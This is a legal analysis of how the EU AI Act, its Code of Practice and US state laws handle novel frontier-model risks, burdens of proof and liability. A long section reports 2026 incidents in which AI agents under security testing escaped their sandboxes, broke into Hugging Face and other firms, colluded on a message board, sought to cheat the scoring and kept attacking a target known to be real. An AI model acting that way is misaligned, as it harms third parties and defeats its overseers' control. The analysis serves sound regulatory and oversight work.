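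If someone discovers a new danger in an older model before August 2027, the Commission can't fine its developer for failing to assess the risk. It might still be able to evaluate the model and require mitigation, since those powers depend on the risk and the transition only postpones the developer's obligations. The developer would reply that a duty to carry out such measures is also an obligation under the Act, and so is postponed too. The question affects fewer models each month, because developers replace their frontier models quickly.

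### The case for restraint

A signatory has good reasons to object if the Commission keeps asking for more. The Commission helped organise the drafting of the Code, found it adequate and encouraged companies to sign. Companies hired staff and built testing programmes around it. If the Commission responds to every new concern with a new demand, they can't plan, and signing is worth little. A demand addressed to one company also leaves its competitors free to release similar models without the same safeguard, so it would be fairer to change the Code for everyone.

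The AI Office also has practical reasons to be cautious about demanding more than the Code asks. The Code works partly because signatories tell the AI Office about their models, and a company that expects each disclosure to lead to an order will disclose as little as it can. The AI Office may also be wrong about a novel risk, because there is little research on it. The European Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that outside evaluators may initially use inconsistent methods, and plans to take this into account when enforcing the Act.

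Some of these objections have a basis in EU law. The principle of proportionality requires the Commission to choose the least burdensome measure that works, so it couldn't withdraw a model if a filter would be enough. The principle of legal certainty requires rules clear enough for companies to know what they must do, which weighs against punishing a company for lacking a safeguard that no one had yet suggested in the Code or the scientific literature.

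The argument from legitimate expectations is weaker. EU courts protect a company's expectations only if an authority has given it precise, unconditional and consistent assurances. The Commission has promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep the Code, but "focus" doesn't rule out looking at other things. Its guidelines describe a "staged and proportionate approach", but they also allow the Commission to withdraw or amend them. Since the Code itself states that following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance, a well-advised company could hardly claim that it expected immunity.

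These arguments are more persuasive against fines than against mitigation orders. It is unfair to punish a developer for failing to do what nobody had asked of it, but requiring it to deal with a danger that an evaluation has since revealed is not a punishment. When a regulator issues such an order, it should show restraint mostly in how it acts. It should talk to the company first, choose the mildest measure that works, and ask the same of competitors with similar models.

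For now, limited staff may restrain the Commission more than the law does. The unit that oversees models with systemic risk is small, and Christoph cites a Pour Demain report recommending at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. He also looks at how the Commission enforced the Digital Services Act, its law on large online platforms. It opened proceedings against X within months, and soon afterwards against others including TikTok and Meta, but none of these cases led to a fine in the first year. If the AI Office follows the same pattern, developers will receive requests and negotiate with the office long before they face penalties.

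### What American states can order

California's SB 53 has no equivalent of Article 93. The state's attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer that fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or departs from its own framework. The Act doesn't empower the attorney general or any agency to order a safeguard that the developer's framework lacks.

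The attorney general has some influence over what a framework contains. The Act lists topics that every framework must address, including how the company assesses catastrophic risks and how it protects its model weights. A framework that omits one of these topics violates the Act, but one that covers them all is lawful even if its safeguards are weak. A company may also weaken its framework later if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

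The Act's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes some novel dangers. It covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and the model must contribute in certain ways, such as by helping to create a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The gradual corruption of public records would not qualify. In Europe, the Commission could at least investigate whether the same problem is a systemic risk.

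The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state could have enforced that standard even if a developer's own framework allowed the deployment. Later amendments removed the prohibition. The state's financial regulator can still write further rules, which could close some gaps for all large developers at once. Those rules probably could not prescribe a particular safeguard, because the Act mainly requires developers to disclose and follow their own plans.

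Illinois also relies on developers' own frameworks. Its annual audits could reveal that a framework overlooks a danger, but such a finding would not by itself give the state the power to require a fix.

States can still use their general laws. California's Unfair Competition Law, for example, lets the attorney general ask a court to stop unlawful or unfair business practices, and a judge could in principle order a company to change how it releases a model. The state would first have to persuade the court that the company's conduct was unlawful or unfair, whereas the European Commission can require mitigation based on its own evaluation and leave the company to challenge the order.

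## Who must prove what when compliance is disputed?

Before fining a frontier developer, the European Commission would probably have to prove that the developer broke the AI Act, even though the Act requires developers to demonstrate their compliance. No EU court has ruled on this conflict. To order a safeguard, the Commission needs only a well-founded concern about a systemic risk. A developer that wants its model out of the systemic-risk category has to make the case itself. Rules like these will decide many disputes about novel risks, because there is usually little evidence about a danger that few people have studied.

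### Burden, evidence and standard of proof

The *burden of proof* determines who loses on a disputed fact when the evidence is evenly balanced. The *burden of producing evidence* is lighter, because a party only has to put forward enough material to give the other side something to answer, not enough to win the argument. The *standard of proof* is how sure the judge or regulator must be.

Suppose a regulator accuses a company of never testing its model for cyber risks, and the regulator has the burden of proof. The regulator produces an email in which an engineer complains that nobody ran the tests. The company will probably lose unless it responds with evidence of its own, such as test logs. If it produces logs and the judge can't decide whether they are genuine, the regulator loses, because it still has the burden of proof.

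English civil courts ask whether a fact is more likely than not, while criminal courts must be sure of guilt. A regulator whose case is 60% likely to be right would win under the civil test and lose under the criminal one. EU courts apply different standards to different types of case. When the Commission accuses a company of joining a cartel, they require precise and consistent evidence and give the company the benefit of the doubt. When it predicts the effects of a merger, it only has to show that harm to competition is more likely than not, as the Court of Justice held in *CK Telecoms* (2023).

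### What a presumption moves

A rebuttable presumption can shift the burden of producing evidence or the burden of proof. In American federal civil courts, it normally shifts only the burden of producing evidence. Once the other side has offered some evidence, the party that started with the burden of proof must still meet it. The presumption of conformity under a European harmonised standard is stronger because it puts the burden of proof on the authority.

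The clearest case concerns an electric lawn mower that the Latvian consumer authority had tested in 2013. Its blade came within 87 mm of the rear wall of its housing, but the 2010 version of the European standard required at least 120 mm. The mower met the 2006 version, which set no minimum distance. Latvia treated the mower as unsafe, and the Commission backed Latvia in a 2015 decision.

The General Court annulled that decision in *GGP Italy v Commission* (2017). The 2006 standard still gave a presumption of conformity until the end of August 2013, because the Commission had never published an earlier end date. The Commission had relied only on the mower's failure to meet the newer standard, without clearly showing that it broke the safety requirements in the law itself. The General Court added that authorities may act against a machine that meets a valid standard, but they must prove that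 it fails those requirements.

The consultancy Rödl & Partner's *Harmonised standards* describes the same division for cosmetics. If the manufacturer followed a harmonised standard, a health ministry has to prove the violation. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to prove that its product conforms.

*GGP Italy* matters for novel risks because standards bodies often add a test only after a danger has come to light. A developer that met the old version of a standard would not automatically be in the wrong. But a manufacturer sells each mower once, whereas an AI developer may offer the same model for years, so the developer would probably lose the presumption from the date the old standard lapsed.

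Following the EU Code has a limited effect on the burden of proof. A signatory can use its records to meet the burden of producing evidence, which leaves the Commission to explain what was missing. But those records don't determine who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

### Why the AI Act points both ways

Article 55(2), in the Future of Life Institute's copy, uses the verb "demonstrate" whether a developer follows a code or chooses other means, and implies that the developer does the demonstrating. It doesn't specify what happens if the demonstration is inconclusive.

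On the other side, Article 48 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights presumes everyone charged with an offence innocent until proved guilty. The Court of Justice confirmed in *Hüls* (1999) that this principle applies to competition fines, even though they are not formally criminal. Regulation 1/2003, the main EU law on competition enforcement, also expressly requires the authority to prove the infringement it alleges. The AI Act has no such provision, but its fines are also large and meant to punish and deter, so a court would probably treat them the same way.

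The procedural rules in the European Commission's Implementing Regulation let the Commission use even its internal documents where they are "necessary to prove an infringement", which suggests that the Commission has the burden of proof. But the phrase comes from a rule about access to documents, so a court wouldn't give it much weight.

A company may have to explain itself despite the presumption of innocence. In *Aalborg Portland* (2004), a cartel case, the Court of Justice accepted that the evidence against a company can be strong enough to require an explanation, and that without one the authority may have proved its case. EU competition law also uses presumptions against companies. For example, a parent company is presumed to control a subsidiary it wholly owns unless the parent shows otherwise.

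The AI Act's duty to demonstrate compliance is therefore easier to reconcile with the Commission's burden of proof than it looks. On the most plausible reading, a developer must produce evidence of compliance, but the Commission must still prove a breach before it can impose a fine. The Commission could fine a developer outside the Code that produced no evidence, because that would breach the duty to demonstrate compliance. It could prove the breach by showing that the developer had produced nothing, without showing that the model was dangerous.

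The Commission would also have to prove intent or negligence, as Article 101 requires. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the Court of Justice read the same condition into the GDPR, whose wording is less explicit. It held that a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the rules, whether or not it actually realised this. A regulator can usually prove this kind of fault from the company's own records.

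### The hacked tax agency

Developers would be worse off if a court followed data protection law on the burden of proof as well. In July 2019 the media revealed that hackers had broken into the Bulgarian tax agency and published personal data. The attack affected more than six million people. One of them sued for about €510 because she feared that criminals would misuse her data. A Bulgarian court dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had neglected its security.

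In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), the Court of Justice held that the break-in did not in itself prove that the agency's security was inadequate, since the GDPR requires organisations to manage risks, not to eliminate them all. But the agency, not the victim, had to prove that its measures were appropriate. *A Closer Look at the GDPR’s Security Requirements* (2024), a case note, calls this the first judgment specifically about those requirements.

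The Court of Justice based the burden on the GDPR's wording, which requires organisations to "be able to demonstrate" that they comply. It also reasoned that organisations have more incentive to get their security right if they have to justify it, and that victims could rarely win if they had to prove what went wrong inside someone else's computer system.

Under the ruling, a court must also examine what the organisation's measures were, how it applied them and what effect they had in practice. It can't treat an expert's report as always necessary or always sufficient proof. A recent review by an independent public authority, for instance, could make a report unnecessary. By analogy, a favourable report from an outside evaluator would help a frontier developer but wouldn't settle the dispute.

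The first half of the ruling carries over easily to the AI Act. If a model causes harm that nobody foresaw, the harm alone doesn't prove that the developer assessed its risks badly. The second half, on the burden of proof, is harder to transfer because the AI Act has nothing for general-purpose models as broad as the GDPR's principle of accountability. The Bulgarian case also involved a claim for compensation, not a fine, and the claimant had no access to the agency's systems, whereas the Commission can demand documents and test the model. The Commission would certainly cite the Court's description of the burden as "a rule of general application", but the Court meant general within the GDPR.

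The tax agency had to show that its measures suited the risks, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. A developer with the same burden would have to show that it searched properly for unknown dangers, which it can do if it kept records. It would not have to prove that there were none, which developers might object is impossible.

### When a company departs from a code

British workplace safety law has a more exact rule for this. Under section 17 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, an employer does not commit an offence just by departing from an approved code of practice. But if the prosecution in a criminal trial proves that the employer failed to observe a relevant provision of the code, the court must treat the matter in question as proved, unless it is satisfied that the employer met the legal requirement in another way.

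If a code calls for guard rails on a scaffold and an employer uses safety nets instead, the prosecution only has to prove that there were no rails. The employer then has to convince the court that the nets satisfied the law, and loses on that point if the court can't decide.

Section 17 gives no matching advantage to an employer that follows the code. It also applies only if an approved code had a relevant provision at the time of the alleged offence, so it doesn't help the prosecution with a hazard that the drafters overlooked. A similar rule for the EU Code would cover somewhat more, because the Code requires signatories to search for unlisted risks. A company that skipped the search would have failed to follow the Code even if the Code didn't mention the danger.

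The AI Act has no equivalent of section 17, but Article 55(2) could have a similar effect. It requires developers "who do not adhere to an approved code of practice" to demonstrate other adequate means of compliance. If "adhere" means following a code, not just signing it, a signatory that breaks the Code has to do this too, just as Meta does. That reading makes sense because a company shouldn't benefit from a promise it has broken.

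Making the company lose a fine case whenever the evidence is evenly balanced would still be a large step beyond that. Britain accepts reverse burdens of this kind in safety law. Section 40 of the same Act makes employers prove that they did everything reasonably practicable, and in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* (2002) the Court of Appeal found this compatible with the presumption of innocence. But Parliament wrote that rule explicitly into the Act, and the EU's legislators wrote nothing comparable about fines under the AI Act.

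### Proof when the science is uncertain

A mitigation order depends on whether the model is dangerous, and scientists may disagree about that. EU courts have dealt with this problem mostly in cases about food and medicines.

In December 1998 the EU banned four antibiotics from animal feed because bacteria in animals might become resistant to the drugs and pass that resistance to bacteria in people. One of the four was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made. The EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, where the concern began, and thought that a full risk assessment needed more data. A new Danish study on live rats then gave further evidence that resistance could spread, but the committee thought it added nothing new. Pfizer challenged the ban and lost in 2002.

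According to Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, the court allowed the EU institutions to act without conclusive evidence and before people fell ill, but not on "mere conjecture". They needed a scientific assessment that was as thorough as possible in the circumstances and based on independent expert advice. They could depart from their committee's opinion if they gave reasons of comparable scientific quality. The judges would not choose between competing scientific views. Segnana approves, arguing that elected institutions should decide how much risk society accepts.

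The AI Act's condition for a mitigation order, "serious and substantiated concern" after an evaluation, seems to require a similar level of proof. The Commission therefore doesn't have to show that harm is more likely than not. If good studies are evenly divided on whether a model harms millions of people, that may well be a serious concern. However, the antibiotics ban was legislation, for which EU institutions have wide discretion, and judges might examine an order against a single company more closely.

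*Artegodan*, a case from the same year (reproduced on BAILII, a free online library of judgments), sets a limit. The Commission had ordered the withdrawal of several appetite suppressants. The court held that the authority must prove that there are grounds for withdrawal. The authority can do so with "solid and convincing evidence" that raises reasonable doubts about a drug's safety or effectiveness, even if the science remains unsettled. The judges insisted that this doesn't reverse the burden of proof.

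The Commission lost on the evidence because it had almost no new data. Medical opinion had shifted towards expecting slimming drugs to work in the long term, and the Commission applied that new criterion to old evidence. In its summary, the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) gives this as an additional reason for annulling the decisions, after finding that the Commission had no power to make them. The Court of Justice later upheld the annulment solely because the Commission lacked that power, so the lower court's reasoning about evidence has less authority.

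A developer could use *Artegodan* to argue that the Commission may not order new safeguards merely because it has become stricter. This argument would rarely defeat a mitigation order, since the evaluation that must come first usually produces new data. It is also weaker for a developer than for a drug company, which has to prove that its product is safe and effective before selling it. The court relied on that requirement when it presumed in favour of authorised drugs, but nobody authorises a frontier model before its release.

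### Contesting the systemic-risk label

The AI Act puts the burden of proof on developers most clearly in Article 52. A developer whose model passes the computing threshold for systemic risk must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can contest the classification with "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the developer fails to demonstrate this, the Commission must reject the arguments and the classification stands. The developer therefore loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The presumption of innocence doesn't rule this out, because classifying a model isn't a punishment.

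The procedure resembles one in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms. ByteDance, which owned TikTok, tried to rebut its classification under that law, and in 2024 the General Court upheld the Commission's rejection of its arguments. Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission has to look further only if the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The AI Act leaves out that word, so its test may be slightly easier to meet.

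The discovery of a novel risk may undo a successful rebuttal. Even if a developer had shown that its model was no help with weapons or hacking, the Commission could designate the model as posing systemic risk if there were evidence of some other widespread harm. The Commission would have to justify the designation using the Act's criteria. After six months the developer could ask for a reassessment, but it would have to give objective, detailed and new reasons.

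Article 52 also helps in interpreting Article 55, because it shows that when the legislators wanted developers to lose for failing to prove their point, they stated that consequence explicitly. Article 55(2) contains no such rule.

### One harm, four developers

Suppose four companies release similar general-purpose models. A year later, several studies find that many heavy users have become emotionally dependent on the models. These users withdraw from friends and can't cope when the service is down. None of the companies ever assessed this risk.

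- The first company met a future harmonised standard.
- The second signed the EU Code and kept it. It considered mental health in its search for unlisted risks, but its tests were short and the research then available gave no sign of dependence.
- The third signed the Code and broke it by testing only for the four risks that the Code specifies.
- The fourth never signed and relies on its own methods.

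All four models exceeded the computing threshold, and no developer contested its classification. The table shows who must prove what at each stage. These requirements are the same for all four companies.

| Decision | Who must prove what | If the evidence is evenly balanced | Settled or inferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classification above the threshold | The developer: no systemic risk | The classification stands | Follows from Article 52; no ruling yet |
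| Information request | Nobody has to prove a breach | The developer must still answer | Settled by Article 91 |
| Mitigation order | The Commission: serious and substantiated concern | The order can stand if the doubt is about the harm | Condition settled; outcome inferred from *Pfizer* |
| Interim measures | The Commission: urgency, and an infringement at first sight | Unclear | Condition settled; outcome open |
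| Fine | The Commission: a breach, and intent or negligence | No fine | Fault requirement settled; burden inferred from the Charter and competition law |

The Commission begins by asking all four companies for documents, and they can't refuse by arguing that the studies are weak. The company that followed the Code can send a record of its search, while the one that broke it has an obvious gap in its file.

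The AI Office then evaluates the models. If it confirms that they encourage dependence, the Commission can require a safeguard, such as limits on how a model presents itself as a companion. Even the company that met the standard can't rely on its presumption here, because the presumption covers its legal duties, not the safety of its model.

The developers' best defence at this stage is that the risk isn't systemic, because simple companion chatbots also cause dependence. The Commission would have to show that greater capability makes the problem distinctly worse. Evenly balanced evidence would weaken the Commission's case more on this point than on the harm itself, because *Pfizer* lets an authority act despite doubts about how serious a danger is but doesn't clearly allow it to assume that it has the power to act.

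The differences between the four developers matter most when the Commission considers a fine for failing to assess the risk, so the next table compares them at that point.

| Developer | What it must produce | What the Commission must prove | If the evidence is evenly balanced | Settled or inferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Met a harmonised standard | Proof that it met the standard | A breach of Article 55 despite the standard, and fault | It counts as compliant; no fine | Presumption settled; its reach over a novel risk inferred |
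| Kept the Code | Its Code records | That its search fell short of Article 55, and fault | No fine, though the Commission may keep investigating | Inferred |
| Broke the Code | An account of how else it met its duties | That the skipped search breached Article 55, and fault | No fine for the missed risk; perhaps one for not showing adequate means | Inferred, and the least certain |
| Never signed | Its alternative means of compliance | That its methods fell short of Article 55, and fault | The same as for the company that broke the Code | Duty to demonstrate settled; outcome inferred |

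The Commission has to prove the breach with or without the presumption, so all four companies should escape a fine for the missed risk if the evidence is evenly balanced. The presumption is more useful earlier on, because the company that met the standard doesn't have to justify its methods, and the Commission can't hold a lack of further explanation against it.

A company that followed the Code has a good defence if its records are detailed. The Commission would have to show that a competent developer would have found a danger the company missed, perhaps by running longer tests or following up complaints from users.

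The third company has a weak defence because, on these facts, the evidence won't be evenly balanced. The Code lists damage to public mental health among its examples of risks to consider. The company promised to look beyond the four specified risks and did not, so it can hardly claim that nobody could have expected it to look. Its defence might still succeed if it could show that a full search would also have missed the dependence. That would answer the charge that it overlooked a discoverable risk, but the Commission could reply that Article 55 required a proper assessment regardless of what the assessment would have found.

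If the fourth company's methods were as good as the Code's, it should do as well as the second company on breach, though it has to work harder to show that they were. *GGP Italy* made a similar point about manufacturers, who may prove safety without following a harmonised standard but will find the other routes "more onerous".

If the Commission fines a developer, the developer can challenge the decision in the EU courts. It has to identify errors in the decision but doesn't have to prove its innocence. The judges will check whether the Commission's evidence supports its finding of a breach and, by analogy with competition law, should resolve remaining doubts in the developer's favour. A developer that challenges a mitigation order has a harder task. If the judges follow *Pfizer*, they will leave the order in place unless the Commission made an obvious mistake in assessing the science.

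## How do the rules apply to the AI agent break-ins of 2026?

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Both companies have signed the whole EU Code. Loss of control and cyber offence were already two of the four risks that every signatory must assess, but it was new for the harm to come during tests rather than from a product that customers were using. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers testing at all, and the European Commission has not formally accused either company of breaking the Act.

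### What happened

On 7 July OpenAI resumed tests of how well its models can find and exploit security flaws. To measure their full abilities, it ran them without the safeguards used in its public products. It intended the agents to work alone and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never planned to release was mainly responsible. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which The Next Web called OpenAI's flagship, also took part. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems.

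Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

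METR's account is less useful for judging OpenAI's own conduct. It mostly covers the week of 7 to 13 July and leaves out how OpenAI investigated the attack. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and METR acknowledges that it was careful not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

The most damaging evidence about OpenAI's conduct is in its own technical report. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised against stopping the test. On 5 July the company found that agents had taken over the software they were using as a message board. It made some repairs and restarted the tests two days later. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response.

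Anthropic found its own incidents only because it searched for them after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had reached real organisations. The company had told its models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing firm, had left a connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained login credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company's data, and carried on after identifying the company as real. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers. An internal research model stopped after identifying its target as real.

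| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Mainly an internal research model; also GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model |
| How the agents reached the internet | By exploiting an unknown flaw | Through a connection left open by mistake |
| When the company first noticed a problem | Late May 2026 | 23 July 2026, although the earliest incidents date to April |
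| Organisations affected | Hugging Face and a few users of other services | Three that Anthropic has not named |

Google similarly reported in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

### What the Commission has done so far

On 31 July, Commission officials confirmed that they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic. The officials told the Reuters reporter Foo that both companies had informed the Commission about the incidents before going public (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August.

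In late August a spokesman announced that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies (Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026)). It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. The Commission didn't name the recipients, and Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said it had left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them (Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026)).

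The Act's scientific panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Virkkunen told the panel that the requests covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. She spoke publicly about the requests in Dublin on 14 October, again without naming companies.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named the companies the same day, reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. According to a summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

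On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. But a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies. That was still the latest news on 6 December, when Stanciuc wrote about the case. Opening proceedings would mean that the Commission was considering a fine, but not that it had found a breach.

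### Does the exemption for testing apply?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development of AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service", as quoted by the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters had never envisaged agents escaping from tests. Küsters, of the European policy think tank cep, agrees in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules because of Article 2(8).

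An anonymous Commission official took the opposite view, telling Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Euronews noted that the incident had affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

The comparison doesn't fit the wording of the Act very well. Under the Act, a company places a model on the market by supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, and OpenAI didn't supply its research model to anyone. An effect on the EU market can help make a risk systemic, but it doesn't mean that an escaped model has been placed on the market. The exemption in Article 2(8) doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as planned testing of an AI system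 outside the laboratory to gather data, which hardly describes an accident.

Bloomberg's sources argued more convincingly that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 expressly covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development. Under the Act's recitals, developers should also evaluate these models before their first release and manage risks throughout a model's life. It would be odd to require a developer to test a model for dangerous hacking skills but allow the developer to run the test carelessly.

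The companies could reply that Article 2(8) makes the whole Act inapplicable, including Article 55. On their reading, the word "development" would still have some purpose, because a flaw that arises in training can cause harm after release. The recitals can't override the exemption.

Much therefore depends on which model did what, and when. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market in July, OpenAI was not testing it "prior to" its release. OpenAI might object that it had never marketed the version with fewer safeguards, but the Commission's guidelines treat everything a developer does with a model after starting its large pre-training run as part of the same model's life. Sol's part in the attack was smaller but not trivial, since its agents copied some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset. For Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, the Commission would have to compare the date of each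 test with the model's EU release date.

The Act is harder to apply to the internal research models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is out of scope. Apollo Research argues that the exemption covers earlier work such as training and experiments, but ends when a company puts a model to work internally. A security test of a prototype looks more like an experiment, so on Apollo's reading it would probably be exempt.

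The Commission might still be able to apply the rules to OpenAI's research model through the guidelines. OpenAI describes the model as comparable in scale to Sol. If both came from the same pre-training run, they would count as one model under the guidelines, and that model had already been on the market for part of its lifecycle. Otherwise, the Commission has a reasonable case over Sol but a weak one over the research model, which did most of the damage.

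### What would following the Code prove?

If the Act applies, both companies will probably point out that the Code requires tests of this kind. Signatories have to find out what their models can do, and a test with every safeguard on would miss much of it. But the requirement for realistic tests doesn't excuse weak containment, and Anthropic itself concludes that test environments need the same security as any other system that runs its models.

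The Code's timetable for risk assessment favours the companies, because "lighter-touch" evaluations are enough during most of a model's development. A signatory could therefore have done every assessment on time and still have had agents break out of a test.

The Code requires a signatory to review its framework when it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. OpenAI seems to have had such a reason between May and July, when it learned that agents had repeatedly reached the internet against instructions. It also can't easily argue that the agents' cooperation was unimaginable, since the Code lists collusion with other AI systems among the sources of risk to consider. The AI Office can ask whether OpenAI reassessed anything before it restarted the tests on 7 July. If OpenAI did not, its adherence to the Code would be in doubt.

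Anthropic has no comparable series of ignored warnings. It began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure and stopped all its cyber tests the same day, which is roughly how the Code expects a signatory to respond to an incident at another company. Its weak point is that the break-ins went unnoticed from April to July. Anthropic admits that checking the internet connections beforehand or monitoring the tests in real time could have prevented them or revealed them sooner.

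The security commitment fits these events less well because it mainly addresses theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release of models, whereas the harm here was to other people's systems. It is relevant to OpenAI because agents gained administrator access inside the company, though it is arguable whether that part of the network counts as the model's "infrastructure" under Article 55. A breach of the commitment would be harder to allege against Anthropic, which ran its tests on separate machines with no access to its sensitive systems.

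Under the Code, signatories have five days to file a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and went public on 21 July. If it told the Commission before the announcement, as officials say, it met the deadline. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July and went public on 30 July, so it met the deadline only if it reported them to the Commission by 29 July. To comply, both companies also had to include the information that the Code requires in a first report.

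The reporting duty in the Act itself is less clear. Its definition of a serious incident covers outcomes such as serious harm to property but doesn't mention hacking. If the testing exemption applies, there was no legal duty to report. At least one developer has since filed a report on another agent incident. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed in September that the Commission had received a report, according to The Standard. Filing a report isn't an admission that the Act applies, since a cautious company would file anyway.

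### What would each side have to show?

To fine either company, the Commission would first have to show that the exemption doesn't cover the test in question. It would then probably have to prove a breach of Article 55 and at least negligence. The break-ins alone wouldn't prove either.

OpenAI's records would be most useful to the Commission for proving negligence. The company says that the leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board or understand its significance. This defence would be weak if a court followed *Deutsche Wohnen*, which also held that a company can be at fault even if its management did not know about the conduct. OpenAI would have a stronger defence if it could show that nobody knew about the flaws its agents exploited and that its repairs on 5 and 6 July were reasonable at the time. Anthropic could argue that it relied on a specialist testing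 firm, although it has said that it approaches the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

Timing may be as large an obstacle as the exemption. All the break-ins the two companies disclosed in July happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaching Article 55. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence, and a court would probably extend this protection to fines of this size. The Commission could then fine a company only for a failure that continued into August, such as a risk assessment that the company had still not corrected.

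A mitigation order avoids the timing problem, since it doesn't depend on a past breach. If an evaluation raised enough concern, the Commission could require stronger containment during tests. The companies could answer that they have already made such changes. They could also raise the exemption again, because the order would regulate the testing of unreleased models, which Article 2(8) excludes.

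### What would a decision establish?

If the Commission decides that the Act applies and the EU courts agree, developers will be legally required to manage the risks of testing. A decision based on Sol being on the market would cover further tests of released models but not tests of prototypes, whereas one based on the risk-assessment argument could cover both. If OpenAI or Anthropic had also complied with the Code, the decision would be the first to show in practice that a signatory can follow the Code and still break Article 55. Following the Code's lighter rules before release would then not be enough to comply with the Act.

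If the exemption protects the companies, a developer could let its agents damage businesses across Europe during a test without breaking the AI Act. The Code's promises about development would be legally binding only for models already on the market, and the EU's legislators would have to amend Article 2(8) to close the gap. Other laws would still apply, as Article 2(8) states for EU law. A legal non-profit and the state of California have each sued OpenAI over the same break-in, and their lawsuits don't depend on the European exemption. A ruling that the exemption applies would also leave open whether the companies had tested carefully, because the case would have ended before that question arose.

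The Commission could also close the case quietly or accept binding commitments on how the companies isolate and monitor their tests. Either would leave the meaning of the Article 2(8) exemption open. A Commission decision against one developer doesn't bind the others, so only a judgment of the EU courts would settle the question for the whole industry.

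## Does following a code protect a developer from lawsuits?

Following a code helps a developer in most lawsuits but is rarely enough to win the case. People harmed by a model can sue without waiting for a regulator, and courts judge the developer under general liability law, which predates the codes. Under that law, a code is evidence of what a careful company does, but following it is a full defense only if legislation makes it one.

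### The tugboats without radios

Most American claims over accidents rest on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. The Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) is the leading decision on whether industry practice sets the standard of care. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a proper radio receiver, so their masters missed a forecast of worsening weather. Four other tows had already taken shelter, partly because of that morning's forecast. One of the two masters admitted that he would have sheltered too if he had received the evening forecast.

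Tug owners at the time generally left it to their crews to bring radios. Judge Learned Hand held that this custom was no excuse, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a useful device. He wrote that courts decide what care requires, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

Courts treat written standards in much the same way. Following one is evidence of care, but a jury can still find that a reasonable company would have done more. The same is generally true of safety statutes, so a developer could comply with California's SB 53 and still be negligent. Breaking a voluntary code is usually only evidence of negligence, but in many states breaking a safety statute counts as negligence in itself if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of accident.

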